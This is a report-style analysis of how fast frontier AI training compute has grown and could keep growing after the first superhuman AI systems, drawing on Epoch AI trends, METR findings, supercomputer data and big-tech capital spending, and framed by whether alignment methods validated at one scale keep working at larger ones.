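# Compute growth between the first superhuman AI systems and their near successors

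## The question and the systems it compares

Compute growth is the rise in the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes compute as the processing power, hardware and capacity that AI systems require. For about a decade, the largest AI systems have used several times more compute each year.

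Several companies aim to build systems that outperform people. If one succeeds and compute keeps growing at its recent pace, the leading systems two or three years later could have ten to a hundred times as much compute behind them as the first one had. That matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Developers can test an alignment method only on systems that exist, and a method that works on the first superhuman system would soon have to work on far larger ones. How large the increase could be is a separate question from whether alignment methods would still work after it.

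### Measuring compute

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Computing speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce one model. Where outsiders know the figure, this total includes the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. Developers can use it to run more copies, run copies faster or have the model reason longer before each answer.

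Most of this work happens on specialised chips, which are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the H100's speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations a second. He gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's newer B200 and projected 6 × 10¹⁵ for its Rubin generation. Because speeds differ, analysts convert mixed sets of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance. One Rubin chip would count as six. The conversion suits training better than inference, where speed often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, so Dean uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of a model a company could run. The compute stock is the total of all AI chips in operation at a given time, measured in H100e. Dean estimated that it was about 8.5 million worldwide at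 the end of 2024, of which OpenAI used about 460,000.

A training run that uses 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, the share Dean assumes, takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 operations a second for 8.64 million seconds.

With numbers of this size it is easier to count in factors of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and growth by a factor k is log₁₀(k) orders of magnitude. Steady growth over several years then follows a simple rule:

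orders of magnitude added = years × log₁₀(annual growth factor)

If compute grows 5× a year for three years, it increases 125× in total (5 × 5 × 5), which the formula gives as 3 × 0.70, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in three years requires growth of about 2.2× a year, and a hundredfold increase requires about 4.6×. Dean's April 2025 projections of 2.25× a year for the world's stock and 3.4× for the leading company would give 11× and 39× over three years. Modest differences in the annual rate compound, so three years at 5× leave about twice as much compute as three years at 4×.

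### The argument in five premises

The concern about successors rests on five claims. "Frontier" in the first of them means the most capable systems of a given time.

1. The compute behind frontier AI systems is growing fast.
2. That growth continues after the first superhuman system.
3. The developers of successor systems use the added compute.
4. More compute makes those systems materially more capable.
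5. An alignment method that developers have validated at one scale may fail at a larger one.

Validating a method means testing it on a given system and finding that it works there. If all five premises are true, alignment methods have to keep working across the whole added range of compute, and developers have only a few years to find out whether they do.

The first premise is based on measurement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, estimates that the largest training runs have grown about 4× a year over the past decade. The second premise is a forecast, which could fail if money, chips or electricity run short, or if people decide to slow down. In 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. According to The Indian Express' *How is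 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

The third premise needs stating because a company with ten times as many chips won't necessarily train a model with ten times the compute. Dean expected the leading company of 2027 to use about 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% for generating training data. He still projected training runs more than twenty times as large as those of 2024, so these other uses would reduce the growth in training compute but not eliminate it.

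Genewein and colleagues leave a wide range of possibilities open on the fourth premise. If each further step in ability needs a multiple of the previous step's compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in ability. If ability instead rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. They think either case is possible, or something in between. The two cases have very different consequences for alignment, since in the first a hundredfold increase in compute might produce a system that its developers still recognise as much the same kind of thing.

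The fifth premise is deliberately weak, since it contains the word "may". Someone who accepts all five premises therefore has reason to test methods again as systems grow, but does not yet have an estimate of how often the methods would fail.

Successive generations also differ in more than compute. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR found the company had made roughly two years of progress, at the historical rate, in a single year, and was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with the research. Better algorithms let the same amount of compute do more, and researchers call the combination of compute and algorithmic efficiency effective compute. A count of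 chips or FLOP alone may therefore understate how much a successor differs from the first superhuman system.

### What "superhuman" could mean

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on the range of work being considered. In 2016, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players, was superhuman at one board game. Genewein and colleagues exclude it and the protein-structure system AlphaFold from their definition of superintelligence because each covers too narrow a range. The exclusion also makes sense for the alignment argument, because a Go program with a hundred times the compute plays better Go but doesn't need different supervision.

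A much wider range comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a superhuman coder comes first, then a superhuman AI researcher, then general superintelligence. *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the forecast dates for the three are within months of each other. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the coding milestone the Automated Coder, meaning full automation of coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

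This lay-off test compares whole workforces, so a company could prefer its AI systems to its engineers even if some of the engineers were still better at certain jobs. The company could also reach that point sooner by running more copies of the same model, so the milestone depends on the company's inference compute as well as the model's ability.

The group also has two higher milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by a similar choice, in which the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

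Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw the line differently, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually every field. To illustrate the ASI threshold, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify 2010 because experts with newer tools might simply build a superintelligence and give it the problem. The range between AGI and ASI is broad, and it includes a system they leave unnamed, which matches experts in every field but does not exceed them.

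Other writers define "AGI" more loosely or more strictly. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and the Indian Express means machines that outperform people on most tasks. A headline announcing AGI could therefore refer to a system about as capable as an average office worker or to one that is much more capable.

"First superhuman system" here means the first AI system to outperform the best people in a stated range of work. Median-level AGI does not do so overall, although Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many individual tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the definition for AI research, and TED-AI meets it for nearly everything; ASI is more capable than both. There will be several first superhuman systems, and the time to a successor can be measured from any of them. The first system that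 is superhuman at AI research is an especially relevant starting point because it can help build its successors.

### Uneven and expensive abilities

These definitions are hard to apply because AI systems improve unevenly, and in 2026 the unevenness became striking. In forecasting, for instance, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these systems are specialised programs that start-ups have built around a general model. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts whom the blog's author consulted thought that AI still trailed top human forecasters on conditional questions. The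 label "superhuman at forecasting" therefore fits AI systems on standard questions but probably not on conditional ones.

Mathematics provides a starker example. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same issue describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing. If the proof is sound, Claude helped prove something no mathematician had proved alone, but because it worked with a human, the case does not show what it could have done unaided, even in mathematics.

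Whether a model is superhuman at a task can also depend on how much anyone is willing to pay per attempt. The same model might outperform every expert on a billion-dollar budget but lose to most of them on a thousand-dollar one. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats that required expensive amounts of compute: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least 4× a year. At that rate, a job that needs a billion dollars of compute today would need about $16 million in three years and $250,000 in six.

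A claim that a system is superhuman should therefore specify the range of work and the inference budget. It should also mention any human help or specialised software around the model that contributed.

The date also needs care, because the first system to cross a threshold may do so out of public view. METR's inquiry covered three unreleased Anthropic models, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the analyst Peter Wildeford's view that companies' internal models are more powerful than their public ones. The time to successors should be measured from when developers complete a system, which may be months before they release it. Outsiders may struggle to date the crossing even afterwards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) study public models and conclude that the abilities relevant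 to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### When the milestones might arrive

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's findings about Anthropic. Until then, the AI Futures Project had expected its milestones somewhat later. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. Their December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update shortened its timelines only slightly.

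After METR published its estimates, Lifland and colleagues used them to calculate that AI assistance was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast for the researcher also supersedes the mid-2028 date for the coder, because a system that can replace the world's best AI researchers could presumably write their code.

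| Milestone | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company prefers it to the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform people at every task | Survey median 2047 (Sarma and colleagues) |
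| Full automation of labour | Machines have the ability, and the economy has put them to use | Survey median 2116 (Sarma and colleagues) |

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets the phrase as a system that could automate virtually all AI research and most of the scientific research that people can do remotely. In the general press, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) also reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI was possible as early as 2027.

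The later dates come from a large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise. The median estimate was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a sign of how much a date depends on the definition used. They add that the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Prediction markets and models based on compute gave earlier central estimates, in the 2030s as of early 2026, while some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years.

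Neither end of this range is well supported. The survey dates from 2023, before most of the progress at issue. The November forecasts depend heavily on a single assessment of a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published in haste, and their methods give dates more than a year apart. Their main model, after they discard runs that do not match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The model behind the February date had just failed to predict the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation for the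 failure.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considers the update right in direction but too large. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. The track record of forecasts also counts against the slow dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitics, and the general public were too slow by the widest margin. AI experts came closer but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too fast, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to eighteen months. Eighteen months is a short test, but this evidence makes a first superhuman AI researcher within a few years considerably more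 plausible than the survey implies. People who follow the field closely still disagree about whether it will arrive in 2027.

The timing also affects how much anyone can know about the successors. If the first such system arrives in 2027 or 2028, its near successors will use chips and data centres that companies are already planning, so current growth rates are a reasonable guide. If it arrives in 2047, measurements from 2026 will be of little use for predicting compute growth in the three years after that.

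### Three senses of "successor"

In everyday usage, a model's successor is the next release from the same company. These releases now follow one another quickly. In November 2026 Zvi, in *AI #195*, noted new models from three companies at about the same time: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, two versions of GPT-6.2 from OpenAI, and two models from Google. The next release need not have much more compute behind it, since even if compute grows 5× a year, it grows only 1.3× in two months. A new release also need not be better at everything. Zvi, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the OpenAI models, more intelligent than what came before but less useful in many ways.

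A successor can also be the model produced by the next large training run, which uses substantially more compute than the last. After a year at the same pace, it would use five times as much, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. This sense is closer to what matters for alignment, but outsiders will find it hard to apply. The three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's inquiry finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October 2026. Three runs completed in about four months cannot all have been large steps up in compute if the company's supply of chips grew at anything like the usual rate, and an outsider can hardly tell which of them, if any, was.

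In the third sense, successors are the most capable systems that exist three years after the first superhuman system, whichever company builds them. If compute grows 5× a year, they would have 125 times that system's compute. Their developers might never have had access to that first system or to its makers' alignment work on it. In this report, "successor" without qualification means this third kind, a frontier system that some developer completes within about three years of the first superhuman one.

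## How fast training compute has grown

The rate of 5× a year in the examples above comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases on AI models and hardware. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the trend line has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end of that interval and 216-fold at the high end.

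### Which models count

The growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch's 5× figure covers language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they were released. A wider measure covers all "notable" models since 2010. Epoch calls a model notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it has historical importance, or a product with many users relies on it. Epoch's headline rate for this group is 4.4× a year, although its table of results, which covers 428 models, lists 4.7× with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3× to 5.2×.

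To get these rates, Epoch plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the annual growth factor, and the confidence interval reflects the models' wide scatter around the line. For example, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 50,000 times as much as an earth-science model that Google DeepMind had published a month earlier. Epoch assumes its compute estimates are unbiased, so the interval does not account for systematic error in them.

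In a longer analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute growth slowed around 2018 for models that were among the ten largest of any kind at release. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which take longer to build. Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

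Epoch left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because it considered them atypical of modern AI. DeepMind trained them by reinforcement learning, and most of the computation went into simulating the games that supplied the training data. Including them raises the frontier's starting point and lowers its growth since 2018 to 3.3× a year.

| Models | Period | Annual growth | 90% confidence interval |
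|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Ten largest models of any kind, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| The same, with the two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable models | Since 2010 | 4.7× (headline 4.4×) | 4.3–5.2× |

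The training compute of notable language models as a whole grew much faster, at 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Epoch attributes this to their low starting point, since they were catching up with the largest systems in other fields until about 2020. Extrapolating from that rate would treat a one-off catch-up as a lasting trend.

Epoch also checked its rates against individual models. GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year from there would give 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5× would give 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The rates fit the data, but Epoch already had the GPT-4 estimate when it chose them. With only the data from before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between rates of about 3× and 7×. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew 1,600-fold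 in just over five years, or 4.2× a year, so compute for the record-holding models has grown a little more slowly than the 5× trend.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

Few developers publish the compute used to train their leading models. Epoch AI describes several ways to estimate it in its search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Where a developer discloses the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data, the calculation is fairly direct, because training compute rises with both. For GPT-4, Epoch instead multiplied the speed of the hardware by the length of the training run. For some models, only the training cost is available. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch inferred a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from that.

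If even the price is missing, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this on models whose true figures it had, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one of the worst cases, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

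Two of Epoch's lists therefore give different compute estimates for important models. One has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other at 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much. For Grok 3 the figures are 4.6 × 10²⁶ and 3.5 × 10²⁶. Errors of this size have little effect on a trend that spans a factor of 10,000. They matter much more for judging whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down, since the gap between the two GPT-4.5 figures equals about nine months of growth at 5× a year.

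### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A developer can increase the compute of a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for frontier models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Annual growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | About 40% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | About 27% |
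| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | About 33% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch measured directly, mainly because different details are missing for different models. When Epoch used only models for which it had all three factors, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the direct figure.

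A fourth factor is utilisation, the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It seems to have risen by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out. The number of chips counts for more among the five largest models, with a share of 48%. Using more and better chips costs more, and Epoch estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has risen 3.5× a year.

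### Why runs may stop getting longer

A separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 frontier language models released since 2020 found that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Epoch AI expects this growth to end when runs reach about nine months. Developers have a reason to stop lengthening their runs, but they can keep buying chips as long as they have the money and suppliers can deliver.

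The reason is the cost of starting early. Suppose a company wants a model finished by a certain date. A longer run gives the chips more time to work, but the company has to start sooner, with older chips and older algorithms. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and that the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.35× a year, which together make 4.05×. A run that starts d years before the deadline therefore forgoes improvements worth a factor of 4.05 to the power d. What the company gets from the run is proportional to

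d ÷ 4.05^d

which is highest when d = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's central estimate. With the uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch's range for the longest worthwhile run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach the central figure in May 2027, but the confidence interval for that date stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

Under the formula, a run of six months or a full year would achieve only about 6% less than the ideal nine-month run, while a run of eighteen months would achieve about 30% less. A company therefore has little to lose by stopping short of nine months, and may prefer to because it gets a product sooner, so run lengths could level off before the limit.

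Faster research would shorten the best length for a training run. If algorithms improved 9× a year, which is two years of progress at Epoch's rate in one year, the best length would fall to just under five months. METR's finding that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one makes this plausible, although METR measured research progress in general, not algorithmic efficiency alone. A first superhuman AI researcher would presumably shorten the best length further, so the successors it helped to build might train for less time than it did.

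If training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls by a factor of 1.4, from 5× to about 3.6× a year. The 5× and 1.4× figures both describe the largest language models since 2020, so 3.6× is the most consistent estimate of the growth that would remain. In the longer series, removing the 1.53× from longer runs lowers growth from 4.17× to 2.7× a year, and multiplying the growth rates for the number and speed of chips gives only 2.4×. Over three years, 3.6× a year compounds to roughly 46-fold growth, compared with 125-fold at 5×.

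Developers could make up the difference with more chips. Epoch mentions building clusters faster or spreading one run over several clusters. To keep the overall rate unchanged, the number of chips per run would have to grow about 2.4× a year instead of 1.7×.

### The machines behind the runs

The growth of AI supercomputers offers a partial check on these figures, because outsiders can often find out more about a supercomputer than about the training run on it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled public data on 500 AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. They fitted trends to the 57 machines that ranked in the top ten when they began operating.

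The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6× a year. Power requirements grew 2.0× a year, and hardware costs grew 1.9×. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which had 27,648 AI chips, needed 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts and had a hardware cost of about $7 billion.

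Machine performance grew 2.5× a year, while the compute used in training runs grew 4× to 5×. Longer runs explain part of the difference, and the choice of machines explains most of the rest. Companies conduct nearly all the large training runs, and the performance of their machines has grown faster than that of government and university machines. When Pilz and colleagues count only company machines and use each machine's speed in its fastest number format, they find that performance grew 3.0× a year. Combined with runs that lengthened 1.4× a year, that allows training compute to grow 4.2× a year. The speed that the largest runs required grew 3.4× a year, but the difference from 3.0× is not statistically significant.

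Throughout the period, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. Some of that margin may be an artefact, since a run does not always use the fastest number format. Even so, developers could enlarge a run without waiting for a new machine if they were willing to take chips from other work. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

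Newer data suggest that the leading machines have kept growing at least as fast. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. That is about 7.5 times the capacity of the original Colossus twenty months earlier, which works out to growth of more than 3× a year. Over the same period, the power needs of the largest sites roughly tripled, to nearly a gigawatt.

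### What is known about recent models

Much less information is available about the training runs themselves after the summer of 2025. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest run for which Epoch has published an estimate. If the largest runs had grown 5× a year from there, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No published estimate is close to that figure. Growth may still have continued, because the developers of the models most likely to have reached it disclose the least.

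*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how much data is missing for 62 AI systems, in an audit that ends on 12 August 2026. Of these systems, 27 are closed (the developer keeps the model's parameters private) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them). All the open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but 19 of the closed ones have none, including every one released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a measurement by METR of how long a task they can complete, which is too few to say with much confidence how ability has risen with compute at the frontier.

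Costa's paper is a single-author preprint and he chose the systems himself, so the percentages do not describe AI models in general. His basic point still holds, because he took most of his compute figures from Epoch, and a gap in his table largely reflects a gap in Epoch's. He also warns against treating the missing values as random. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model trained with about 1/170 of the compute used for Grok 4, which had come out two days earlier. If analysts keep adding models like Kimi K2 to the trend while the largest closed models drop out, measured growth will slow even if actual growth does not.

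There is, however, some evidence of a real pause. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Earlier generations of GPT had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Growth slowed at other developers too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by 56.

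The 5× trend held because Epoch fits it to the largest models, which were often not the most capable. According to Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This somewhat weakens the first premise, which is about the most capable systems, because their training compute grew much more slowly than that of the largest models for about two years.

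Epoch attributes the change to a new use of reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text in pre-training, then learns to do tasks well in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Then developers found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, a company could match a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic was already ahead of it in coding.

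Savings of this kind are hard to repeat. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this type of post-training tenfold every four months. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of pre-training and 1 of post-training. The first tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 units to 110, and the second raises it to 200. The third raises it to 1,100, more than ten times the original total within a year. Reinforcement learning can grow very fast for a while with little effect on total training compute, and then make up most of it. For this reason, Epoch expected in September 2025 that the old trend would return and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

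Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what to count as training compute. The model's attempts at its tasks are inference, but they are also used to train it. Memory speed often limits inference, so a cluster may complete fewer operations per day than it does in pre-training, and an estimate based on the number of chips and days could be too high. Epoch also asks whether a model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote training material for it. Epoch excluded the AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into generating data by reinforcement learning. That decision seems harder to defend now that this is a standard part of how developers train their best models.

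Most counts of training compute omit the experiments that lead up to the final training run. Epoch AI found from media reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

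OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is still no public figure to check Epoch's prediction against. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for the two months after the release include no new estimate of training compute, and neither do the later items in its *Our latest work*, which run to 3 December 2026. Epoch can still track the developers' total compute. It estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, but that spending also covers inference and experiments.

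The available hardware at least sets an upper limit on how much compute developers could have used. Colossus 2 has fifteen times the capacity of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example, so running all of it for a hundred days at 40% of peak speed would provide about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times the training compute of Grok 4 and slightly more than the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the 5× trend implies for November 2026. A developer could therefore have kept pace with the trend at a single site if it used the site for nothing else during those hundred days.

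## What spending, chips, power and construction time allow

Colossus 2 is large enough for one training run that keeps to the 5× trend, but staying on the trend a year later would require a machine five times as powerful. Whether companies can build it depends on how much they spend, how much computing power a dollar buys, and whether suppliers can deliver the chips, electricity and buildings. The argument's second premise, that growth continues after the first superhuman system, depends on the same things.

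For the industry as a whole, the accounting is short:

new compute = money spent on chips × performance per dollar

Growth rates multiply in the same way. If spending rises 1.7× in a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much performance, companies can buy 2.5× as much new compute as the year before. But when memory or electricity runs short, extra money raises prices and lengthens order backlogs, and adds no compute until suppliers expand.

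### What companies spend and what it buys

Most of the money comes from four companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, now goes mainly into data centres and the chips in them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their capex at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. That quarter's spending was also 84% of what the four spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capex grew about 70% in 2025, which implies that the four spent a little over $400 billion that year. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026.

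| Company | 2026 capex expected in January | 2026 capex expected in October | Spent in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
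| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

Microsoft was the only one to lower its forecast between July and October, by $5 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed other companies' delays in delivering capacity and said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year after inflation, according to Epoch AI. With spending growing 70% a year, the computing power purchased grows 2.5× a year. Epoch finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown at that same rate since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about 6×.

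The 49% is an average. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending, so a forecast for any particular year depends on when the next generation of chips arrives. Capex covers data centres as well as chips. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. If those proportions stay the same, compute still grows at the combined rate, but rising prices would slow it. Meta said that an earlier increase in its 2026 forecast reflected higher component prices, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

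For 2027, the companies have offered adjectives but few numbers. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta (2026) is still working on its budget but plans to keep "investing aggressively". Outside forecasters have been more specific:

- The rating agency Moody's expects more than $1 trillion from six companies (the four plus Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips), according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026).
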